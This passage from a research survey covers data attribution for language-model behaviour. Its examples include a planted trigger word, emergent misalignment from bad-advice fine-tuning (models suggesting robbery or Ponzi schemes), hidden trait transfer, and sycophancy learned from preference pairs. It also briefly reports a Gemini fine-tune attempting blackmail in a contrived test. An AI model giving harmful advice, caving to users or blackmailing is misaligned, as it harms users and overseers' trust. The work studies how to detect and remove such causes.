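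The two results for seed 1 led to different verdicts, but their intervals are wide enough that both are compatible with a true value of about 0.57. The average over all five sets of responses that Nautiyal generated is 0.54, so there may be a weak signal that no single run can establish. Adjusting for fluency may also have removed part of a real signal, because rewarding QZXBT makes responses containing it more probable.

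### What survives at the trigger tokens

One signal appeared on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone with two targets. The first came from QZXBT where it occurs in the model's own responses, often mid-sentence. For the second, Nautiyal placed the word at the start of a reply.

| Target | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word where it occurs in responses | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
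| Word placed at the start of a reply | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

The model's output layer shows how the same word can give opposite gradients. There, the gradient for one token is the product $(p-e)\,h^\top$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities of all tokens, $e$ is 1 for the actual token and 0 for the rest, and $h$ is the internal state that the model has computed from the preceding text. The dot product of two such gradients is

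$$\big[(p-e)\cdot(p'-e')\big]\,(h\cdot h').$$

If the token is the same both times, the first factor can't be negative. The sign then depends on $h\cdot h'$, which measures how similar the two contexts are. A target built in the wrong context can therefore rank the relevant rollouts last.

*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on form when questions from five benchmarks were put into seven answer formats. After correction for noise, gradients from different benchmarks had a cosine of about 0.4 when the answer formats were of the same kind, while gradients from the same benchmark had a cosine of about zero when the formats were of different kinds.

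The remaining signal shows only that gradients for one word resemble other gradients for that word in similar contexts, and a text search for QZXBT would find the same places more easily. As with the invented facts, the relevant evidence is in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole response hides it. Nautiyal leaves open whether the approach would work for something like flattery, which is spread across a response.

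These results come from one author, one small model and one planted word. Because of the supervised warm-up, reinforcement learning only strengthened a behavior the model already had. The retraining check used runs that predate Nautiyal's checks for faulty restarts, which later caught one invalid run. The fluency test did not cover TRAK or TracIn. The explanation for gradient size applies to how GRPO scales rewards, so other algorithms may behave differently.

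### When the learner collects its own data

In reinforcement learning, removing an example also changes the data the model later trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* therefore distinguishes replay, which keeps the later data as recorded, from an intervention that lets the changed model collect new data.

In the simplest example, a learner makes two observations, and the outcome equals the second one. If the weight of the first observation changes by $\epsilon$, the second equals 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\epsilon})$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the learner affects its data. Replay gives an effect of zero because the recorded second observation stays the same. But if $\gamma=4$, deleting the first observation ($\epsilon=-1$) cuts the probability of a 1 from 50% to about 2%. The recorded data look the same for every value of $\gamma$, so no analysis of those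 data alone can determine the true effect.

The two effects can have opposite signs. For example, a learner chooses between two levers, picking lever A with probability $p$. A rewarded pull of A raises the log-odds of $p$ by $\eta/p$, and a rewarded pull of B lowers them by $\eta/(1-p)$. Suppose every pull is rewarded, an earlier pull of A has brought $p$ to 0.5, and $\eta$ is 1.5. The next pull will raise $p$ to 0.95 if the learner picks A, or lower it to 0.05 if it picks B.

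Giving the earlier pull slightly more weight raises $p$ before the next pull. In replay, the recorded next pull stays fixed, and the higher $p$ makes a step towards A smaller or a step towards B larger. In both cases, the change in the step outweighs the higher starting point, so the final $p$ falls by about 0.0009 for every 0.01 added. If the learner pulls again instead, it is more likely to choose A, and the expected final $p$ rises by about 0.008 for the same increase.

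This example needs large steps. The same paper proves that if the learner never comes close to certainty, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the effects shrink only in proportion to it. In practice the gap may often be small. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a sample's influence over several rounds of training, with a separate term for its effect on later data. On two simulated robots, the paper compares these estimates with the results of retraining in which the changed model collected new data. Including the separate term raised the linear datamodeling score from 0.191 to 0.192 on one robot and left it at 0.218 on the other.

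The comparison covered only two rounds, which leaves little time for changes in the data to build up, and scores near 0.2 leave most of the variation unexplained. Liu and colleagues warn that the result may not hold everywhere. They also found samples in a simulated Moon landing that looked harmful over the next round but helped in the long run. Methods that use only recent data can miss such effects. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) introduced such a method. Nautiyal used a version of it as a baseline, and it found none of the boosted rollouts because it searched only late in training.

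Data from one model can also carry a habit into the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. Investigators compared responses to the same task with and without these words, and found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured responses with the words in 76.2% of datasets. They identified the reward without needing gradients, but OpenAI did not report retraining a model without it. The habit also spread to responses without the personality prompt, and investigators found many examples containing the words in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often.

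## Emergent misalignment from a known set of bad examples

Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice about one narrow subject can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and co-workers discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure programs. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports a survey in which experts failed to predict the effect.

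Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of questions had no such effect, so the wrong answers must be the cause.

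Emergent misalignment is a favourable case for attribution because the cause lies in a dataset the researchers added themselves, and the model rarely misbehaves before being trained on it. Nautiyal's model, by contrast, had already learned its trigger word in the warm-up. But the bad examples in emergent misalignment may be largely interchangeable. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they call a toxic persona, that was active in all their misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. If most of the bad examples strengthen this one feature, a model trained without many of them can still misbehave.

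### Removing half of a mixed dataset

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee (2026) used emergent misalignment to check several attribution methods. Most of the methods then failed on ordinary assistant habits. For the check, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chatbot conversations. The financial advice came from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where models trained on the paper's datasets gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time. Each method selected 6,000 of the 12,000 examples for removal. Rosser and Lee then retrained the model on the rest and asked it each of eight general questions 100 times.

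They compared EK-FAC with three methods that use no gradients of the training loss. The first measures how fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activations on each training example and compares this with the shift on questions that elicit the behaviour. The second is a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the activations of good answers from those of bad ones. In the third, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rates every example against a description of the behaviour.

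| Selection method | Bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 (50.3%) | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 (70.8%) | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 (67.6%) | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 (76.4%) | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 (97.3%) | 163 | 0% |
| Known source labels | 6,000 (100%) | 0 | 0% |

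EK-FAC found 70.8% of the bad examples, but removing the examples it selected lowered misalignment by only 1.8 percentage points more than removing random examples. With about 800 answers per condition, sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size.

The 70.8% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random half of the data would contain about half of the bad examples. EK-FAC also left 1,751 bad examples in the data, which may be more than enough to misalign a model. But the number left can't be the whole explanation, because the activation method left more and still cut misalignment to half of EK-FAC's level. If only that number mattered, EK-FAC's result would fall between those of the activation method and the probe, somewhere from 3% to 6%.

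EK-FAC may therefore have removed the less harmful examples and left the more harmful ones. The share of bad examples found doesn't measure this, because every bad example counts equally. Rosser and Lee do not explain the result, but *Concept Influence* suggests a possible reason. In one of its tests, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Standard influence functions gave high scores to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and dining, which had more to do with these incidental details than with the violence. Training noise could also explain the result, since Rosser and Lee report a single rate for each condition.

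The judge's task was easy because all the bad examples were about finance and came from a different dataset than the ordinary conversations. A search for financial vocabulary would probably have found most of them too. The judge's score of 0% also depends on the questions used in the evaluation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a model trained on a mixture of bad and benign data can behave well on ordinary questions and badly when a prompt resembles the bad data. So Rosser and Lee's general questions might miss misbehaviour that the 163 remaining examples cause only in conversations about money. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* also found that longer prompts substantially shifted the measured rates.

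### Bad examples of unequal strength

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether some bad examples matter more than others. The researchers used three of Wang and colleagues' datasets, which contain wrong advice on cars, careers and education, and trained on 5,900 examples from one dataset at a time. They ran most experiments on OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, and repeated some on ten Qwen and Llama models. Each model answered each of 44 test questions ten times. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned.

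The behaviour proxy was designed to cancel shared features. For each question $q$, Paulo and colleagues took the misaligned model's ten answers $y_{qi}$ and weighted the gradient of each by how much worse it was than the average answer to that question. With $m_{qi}$ for the badness of an answer and $\bar m_q$ for the average, the gradient of the behaviour is

$$\nabla B=\sum_q\sum_{i=1}^{10}(m_{qi}-\bar m_q)\,\nabla\log p(y_{qi}\mid q).$$

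The ten weights for a question add up to zero, so anything that contributes equally to all ten gradients, such as writing in English or giving advice, cancels out. GRPO compares responses in a similar way. If Rosser and Lee's target was just the loss on bad answers, shared features would have had more influence on their results, which could be another reason for EK-FAC's weak result.

Paulo and colleagues ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and with the cosine between gradients. For comparison, they used WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. It labelled every bad example as harmful, so they ranked the examples by its confidence scores. They retrained 12 times for each selection, using four initialisations and three data orders. The table gives approximate rates for OLMo trained on career advice, with influence scores from EK-FAC.

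| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

The bad examples clearly differ in their effects. Repeating the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference, so shorter training does not explain the results. Ranking by training loss or length predicted little. Cosine similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC, perhaps because the proxy had already removed much of what the curvature correction would otherwise suppress. A proxy built from half the test questions worked as well on the full set as one built from all of them, so the scores were not just fitted to particular questions.

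Paulo and colleagues also trained models on only small selections of the data. Models trained on 1% of the data (59 examples) showed little misalignment. With 5% (295 examples), even a random selection produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset did, and the rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which examples they kept. When they repeated the examples to match the original number of training steps, the most influential 1% reproduced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% had almost no effect.

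To test whether the scores were informative beyond the two extremes, they divided the ranked data into ten equal groups and trained on each separately. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced one about 20 points lower. Across the groups in between, misalignment mostly rose with influence, though not at every step.

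Part of the difference comes from how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on the least influential fifth of the data, it gave bad advice on the training subject just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full dataset.

Paulo and colleagues' last filtering test used a mixture of half bad and half good advice. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. WildGuard's top fifth therefore contained more bad examples, but removing EK-FAC's top fifth reduced misalignment slightly more. The method that found more bad examples also reduced misalignment less in Rosser and Lee's test, where EK-FAC found more of them than the activation method did.

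### Why the chosen examples matter

The most and least influential examples differ visibly. One of the most influential tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential recommends an introductory course to an engineer with 14 years' experience who asked for an advanced one. To test this impression, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation of why the chosen examples matter more, and that their scores can't show how different types of examples interact.

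In their results, a model trained only on the least influential fifth of the data becomes misaligned, yet removing that fifth from the full dataset raises misalignment by almost 10 points. Redundancy alone could explain a small effect from deletion, but not an increase in misalignment. One possible explanation is that the model's behavior ends up about as bad as the average advice it sees. Mildly bad advice would then make a well-behaved model worse but moderate the effect of more extreme advice. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) likewise argues that the effect of harmful examples depends on the structure of the dataset and on how hard the task is for the model.

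Influence also depends on the model. Influence scores from different training runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores usually worked, but not as well as filtering with OLMo's own scores.

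### An earlier filtering result

Paulo and colleagues computed their scores with Bergson, an open-source library. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe another success with emergent misalignment. Filtering by attribution scores reduced misalignment as much as filtering with WildGuard, and in some cases more. They give no rates for this result, which comes from "Mitigating emergent misalignment with data attribution", a 2025 workshop paper by Louis Jaburi and co-workers.

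The workshop paper does not independently support the 2026 study, because four of its five authors also wrote *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, which credits Jaburi with work on an earlier version of the project. Two of them also co-wrote *Concept Influence*, which ran similar retraining tests on mixtures of half benign and half bad data. In those tests, models trained on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of the examples could become substantially more "evil", as rated by a language model, than models trained on the whole mixture. Rosser and Lee, a separate group, ran the test in which EK-FAC did little better than chance.

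### From a set to its members

In the retraining experiments with OLMo, removing these 1,180 examples of career advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 45% to 40%, while removing an equal number at random barely changed it. This suggests that, with this model and training recipe, the examples as a group cause some of the misalignment, but it does not establish that each one contributed.

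A set of training examples can have a clear effect even when the scores of individual examples are unreliable. Quirke and colleagues tested Bergson by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 400 random subsets of a text collection, and found a correlation of about 0.3 between EK-FAC's predictions and the actual outputs. If the effects of examples add up and the subsets are of equal size, this is also the correlation between individual scores and individual effects, apart from training noise. If both also follow a normal distribution, the examples in the top fifth by score have an average effect 0.42 standard deviations above the overall mean. That is easily enough to matter across a thousand examples, but about a third of them have a below-average effect.

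Checking each of the 5,900 examples' scores with 12 retraining runs would take 70,800 runs and would probably still detect almost nothing. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered misalignment by about 5 percentage points, an average of 0.004 points per example. With 440 answers per run, a single answer changes the measured rate by 0.23 points, more than fifty times as much.

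## Filtering for assistant habits and sycophancy in OLMo 3

In the emergent-misalignment experiments, researchers identified about a thousand training examples whose removal had a measurable effect. Two studies from 2026 looked for a similar group of examples behind a chatbot's everyday habits, and for most habits they found none. Both used the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. Its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes the training data and saved copies of the model from each stage of training, so outsiders can repeat a stage with altered data. General pretraining is followed by mid-training, which concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, then by supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and then by preference training, in which the model learns to favour one of two answers to the same prompt.

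### Seven habits

Rosser and Lee studied supervised fine-tuning. They started from OLMo 3 after mid-training and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample that kept the proportions of Ai2's full dataset. To save compute, they trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original parameters fixed. They then chose seven habits that were stronger after fine-tuning than before:

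- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

For each habit, they wrote 100 questions and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the answers. They ranked all 25,000 training examples with the four kinds of method from their emergent-misalignment check: EK-FAC, activation shifts, a probe and a language-model judge. For each ranking, they deleted the top 10% or the top 25% and trained a new adapter on the rest. As a control, they deleted an equal number of examples at random.

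Rosser and Lee expected that deleting 5% or 10% of the data would be enough. But deleting the top 10% generally worked no better than deleting a random 10%, except for refusal, and deleting 25% did little better. Deleting the probe's selection for ethical frameworks produced a model that scored low on that habit, but the model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other habit. That training run had largely failed to produce an assistant, so the low score isn't evidence that the deletion affected ethical frameworks specifically.

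Each 10% deletion removed 2,500 of the 25,000 examples, but the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. About 0.2% of the examples, or 50, contain the word "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". A more direct test would delete those 50, since the rankings may have missed some of them. The judge, for example, had instructions to ignore an example's topic and look for deference, hedging and uncritical acceptance, criteria that fit some of the seven habits better than others.

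For the habit of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted increasing amounts of data, either in the judge's order or at random. The judge's order never did better, and the habit weakened at about the same rate either way, as one would expect if it depends on how much fine-tuning data remains and hardly at all on which examples remain.

The strangest result was that the share of answers containing bold text did not fall when Rosser and Lee stripped the marks for bold type from the training data. Stripping the marks is a stronger intervention than deleting examples, because every edited example trains the model on an answer without bold. That should discourage the habit even in a model that already had it, so the result needs replication before anyone relies heavily on it.

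### The same habits from code alone

Instead of deleting selected data, Rosser and Lee next fine-tuned one model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the habits still appeared. The model fine-tuned only on code still leaned liberal and presented both sides. The habits of using bold text and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase.

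The conversations that look most relevant to politics or ethics are not necessary for these habits, because the coding problems alone are enough to produce them. Even if a method ranked those conversations perfectly, deleting them would change little.

Refusal gave a different result. Rosser and Lee took the quarter of the data that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal and added it to the coding problems. The retrained model refused again, and did so more often than the model trained on the full sample without its top 10%. Deletion and addition therefore both show that these examples contribute to refusal. A matched control would add a random quarter of the data instead, since it would also contain some refusals.

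### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the habits that survived filtering. One is that fine-tuning teaches these habits through a faint signal spread over nearly all the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that such signals exist. In that paper, a teacher model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes only sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers acquires the trait.

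The other explanation is that the model already had the habits after mid-training, as parts of one or more assistant personas. Fine-tuning would then only elicit them by making the model behave more consistently like an assistant.

The failed deletions and the code-only results fit both explanations, because in either case the remaining examples are enough. Telling the explanations apart requires looking at the model before fine-tuning. But that model often drifts off topic and doesn't answer the question, which makes any habit of answering hard to observe. Only 14.5% of its responses scored above zero on a separate test of whether they were usable assistant answers, compared with 49% after fine-tuning.

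To deal with this, Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", a common opening in its own reasoning, and separately restricted the comparison to usable answers. Both steps moved the mid-trained model's scores towards those of the fine-tuned model, and for some habits the difference disappeared. Clear differences remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the three habits that had been weak or absent after training on code alone.

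They also took answers in which Ai2's own fine-tuned model showed a habit, cut each one off just before the habit appeared, and had both that model and the mid-trained model continue it. They conclude from the continuations that most of the habits were generic chatbot behaviour that the mid-trained model already had, but that their fine-tuning did teach the model to refuse and to validate feelings.

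However, a taught habit can be hard to filter out. Deleting examples reduced refusal but not the validation of feelings. Fine-tuning still has a causal role in an elicited habit, since the model shows the habit much less without fine-tuning, but the habit cannot be attributed to particular fine-tuning examples.

Mid-training used 100 billion tokens and included Tülu 3, an earlier instruction dataset that Ai2 reused in building the fine-tuning data. A deleted fine-tuning example may therefore have similar examples in the mid-training data, which the experiment doesn't remove. To reduce this problem, Rosser and Lee repeated some of the work from a copy of OLMo 3 saved before mid-training. Only 0.6% of that model's responses were usable as assistant answers, and the "Okay" opening didn't help. After four times as much fine-tuning, the model showed mostly the same habits.

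From this earlier starting point, deletion worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at 10%, and training on narrow categories such as code reproduced the habits less fully. Both results suggest that mid-training makes the habits easier to elicit. But the evidence is thin, because Rosser and Lee repeated the deletions for only two habits. The models that scored lower on a habit were also often worse assistants, so failed training may again explain part of the apparent effect.

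The main limitation is scale. Fine-tuning taught the small model to format its replies, and it separated its reasoning cleanly from its answer in 97.6% of responses, up from 35.2%. But only about half of its answers were usable, compared with 98% for Ai2's released model, which was trained on about a hundred times as much data. A short adapter run may mostly elicit what the model has already learned, while the model can learn more from a full run. These experiments therefore can't rule out that filtering would work better on the full run.

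### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The second study found a cause of sycophancy in preference training, though not in any small group of examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of answers the model then changed to a wrong one. For OLMo 3, this rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training, and it stayed there through the final stage of reinforcement learning.

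Ai2 used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each example contains a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and training minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly each pair moves the model. The gradient is proportional to $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)$, so equal contributions from the two answers cancel and the model learns from the differences.

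The most obvious possible cause is pairs in which the chosen answer gives in to the user. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations. A keyword search followed by an automated check left 11 pairs in which the user raised a factual correction, and none showed the behaviour. To check whether the model could have learned a more general tendency to agree, Blank and colleagues had a language model rate how far each answer endorsed the user's stated views. Chosen and rejected answers scored almost the same on average. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so on its face the dataset rewards correcting the user.

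### Changing who wrote the answers

In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. Training on this half alone produced even more sycophancy than training on the full dataset. On the same test, the large model gave in 13.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the small one.

Blank and colleagues then swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, and kept the prompts and answers the same. The model trained on the original labels gave in about 35% of the time, or 38.1% in the detailed results. Training on the swapped labels lowered the rate to 0.6%, from 12% before this training.

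The theory of DPO helps explain why the trained model became much more sycophantic than the model it was learning from. If one writer $C$ produces all the chosen answers and another writer $R$ all the rejected ones, the ideal solution of the training problem is

$$\pi_\theta(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two writers give to an answer. Training does not copy $C$. It takes the model's existing tendencies and multiplies them by the ratio between the writers. If $C$ gives in more than twenty times as often as $R$, the ratio is large even though $C$ itself seldom gives in. The formula does not explain how a difference on ordinary prompts carries over to conversations in which a user objects, since the data contain almost none.

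Two other results support this account. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to only 21%, while six other training methods that use both preferred and rejected answers raised it to 32–45%. The effect also appeared in Tülu 3, which Ai2 built from a Llama model. Its official preference training had reduced sycophancy from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts from that training but had the two Qwen models write new answers, the rate rose to 27%.

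They also trained OLMo 3 with other pairs of writers. Across 15 pairs, the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. The relationship is strong, but model size could account for some of it, because larger models in two of the three families also tended to be more sycophantic. Some pairs in the detailed results help separate the effect of the writers' size from that of their sycophancy.

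| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Writers' own rates | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% and 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |

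In the OLMo-2 family, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and the trained model became more sycophantic when the smaller model's answers were chosen, which supports Blank and colleagues' explanation. The last two rows are evidence against it. The two Qwen models there are about equally sycophantic, the smaller slightly more so, yet choosing the larger model's answers raised the trained model's rate of sycophancy and choosing the smaller model's answers lowered it. Each row describes one trained model, so noise could explain the six-point difference between the OLMo-2 rows, but it is less likely to explain the 18-point difference between the Qwen rows. Something else that varies with model size, perhaps the quality or length of the answers, probably matters too.

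The experiment shows that the pair of writers is a cause, because nothing else changed, but it doesn't show which difference between the writers is responsible. Reversing the labels also reversed every other difference between a good model and a weak one. The reversed model answered 39% of the full set of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58% for the original, partly because it often ran out of space before answering.

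The swap also didn't make the model firm in general. All the rates above come from objections that don't propose another answer. When the user insisted on a specific wrong option, the reversed model still gave in 82% of the time. OLMo 3 gave in to such objections about 97% of the time both before and after preference training. Preference training instead changed how readily an already pliable model gives in to vaguer objections.

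### A filter that had worked on another behaviour

Blank and colleagues also tried to find the responsible pairs with a method that had shown promise in earlier work. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used it to trace a different side effect of preference training in OLMo 2, the previous generation. The model had learned to comply with certain harmful requests when a formatting instruction was added, though it refused them otherwise. One example was a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words.

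For each of 150 such requests, Xiao and Aranguri took one answer from the model before preference training and one from the model after it. They ran both answers through the earlier model and subtracted the average internal activations for the first answer from those for the second. The mean of these differences is a direction that represents the change in behaviour. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's average activations from the chosen response's, then ranked the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the direction. This resembles gradient alignment, but uses activations instead of gradients.

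They then retrained the model on altered versions of the 378,000 pairs. Deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. The probe did worse than a language-model judge and a gradient method at the smallest deletion size, but better than both at larger ones. In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the prompt asks for something crude or explicit, the chosen answer complies, and the rejected answer refuses.

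Deleting up to 60,000 pairs by this method had little effect on sycophancy in OLMo 3. One failed filter is weak evidence that no filter could work, and the replication differed in how it computed the direction. Blank and colleagues ran the later answers through the later model and the earlier answers through the earlier one, so their direction also includes any other changes training made to the activations.

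The failure is more convincing because a second method, logit-linear selection, also had little effect. It scores each pair by how much a system prompt shifts the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The prompt here told the model to yield to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs written by the two Qwen models produced at most 3 points more sycophancy than training on a random 25,000, and no more with OLMo's own training settings. On an older preference dataset without a fixed pair of writers, the same selection clearly raised sycophancy, so the method can work when the signal is much stronger in some pairs than in others.

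Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that preference training on OLMo 3's data also had the side effect of making models less robust to certain harmful requests. According to Ai2, researchers could use the published answers to identify individual examples associated with this change and test targeted fixes. *Predictive data debugging* also describes a cluster of fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, which preference training had made OLMo more willing to write. Whether attribution can find a small set of responsible examples therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the dataset.

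### When every example carries the feature

A ranking can't detect a feature that all the examples share equally. Split the push from example $i$ into a part $a$ that is common to every example and a part $r_i$ that is peculiar to it. If $v$ is the direction that strengthens the behaviour, the example's score is

$$v\cdot(a+r_i)=v\cdot a+v\cdot r_i .$$

The first term is the same for every example, so the order depends only on the second. If the behaviour comes entirely from $a$, the highest-ranked examples are the ones whose peculiarities happen to point along $v$, and each may have contributed no more than any other. Their scores may all be correctly high, but the differences between them carry no information about the cause.

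Retraining without the top-ranked examples doesn't help much either, because the remaining examples still supply $a$. To measure how many examples are needed, Blank and colleagues trained on random samples of the pairs written by the two Qwen models.

| Pairs used | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

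Training on a random 75,000 pairs almost matches the 32% that OLMo 3 reached with all 260,000. A filter that deletes 60,000 pairs can therefore change the result substantially only if those pairs affect it far more than the average pair does.

Deleting nearly all the data reduces sycophancy, but it also prevents the model from learning whatever else the data contain. Sycophancy and the model's ability to tell chosen from rejected answers rose along similar curves as the number of training pairs increased, so a low sycophancy rate after training on 10,000 pairs may mean only that the model has learned little of anything.

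An experiment cannot estimate the effect of a property that never varies in its data. Every deletion compares one set of Qwen-written pairs with a smaller set, also written by Qwen. To show that the writers matter, an experiment has to include a dataset with different writers but the same prompts and number of examples. The label swap and the replacement of the answers in Tülu 3 both do this.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) similarly argues that, in supervised fine-tuning, attribution by deletion works when a behaviour depends on a few particular examples but fails when any sufficiently large part of the data produces it. The researchers fine-tuned a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the model tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to attempt blackmail in a contrived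 test. With the answers that came with OLMo's data, neither trait persisted. For some small groups of prompts, changing the source of the answers removed a trait, although dropping the prompts did almost nothing. A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong, hardly depended on the source of the answers.

In the narrow form of subliminal learning, a trait passes between models that share initial parameters. Neither study fits this form, because Qwen and OLMo started from different parameters, as did the two Gemini models. The answers must therefore contain something that a model that started from different parameters can learn from, even if readers and filters don't detect it.

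### Comparing whole datasets

Swapping writers requires a prior suspicion about them, but a method that compares whole datasets might suggest what to change without one. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this in *GhostBusters* (November 2026) using Phantom Transfer, a setup that provides answers from a teacher model with a planted trait and from a clean one. They report that GradDiff, an unsupervised method, can identify the planted trait.

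This is evidence that a signal spread across a dataset can be recovered even when looking for suspicious documents is of little use. But it is a favourable case, because the researchers know there is a trait to find and have a clean dataset for reference. A developer who notices an odd habit in a new model usually has neither. A trait found this way must still be tested by retraining. Blank and colleagues' datasets would be a harder test of such methods. They pair the same prompts with answers from different writers and lead to very different rates of sycophancy, but nobody planted the difference.

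## Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Rosser and Lee's deletions may have failed because the rankings picked the wrong examples, or because deletion was too weak an intervention on the right ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They selected one set of examples, then either deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and replaced the answers.

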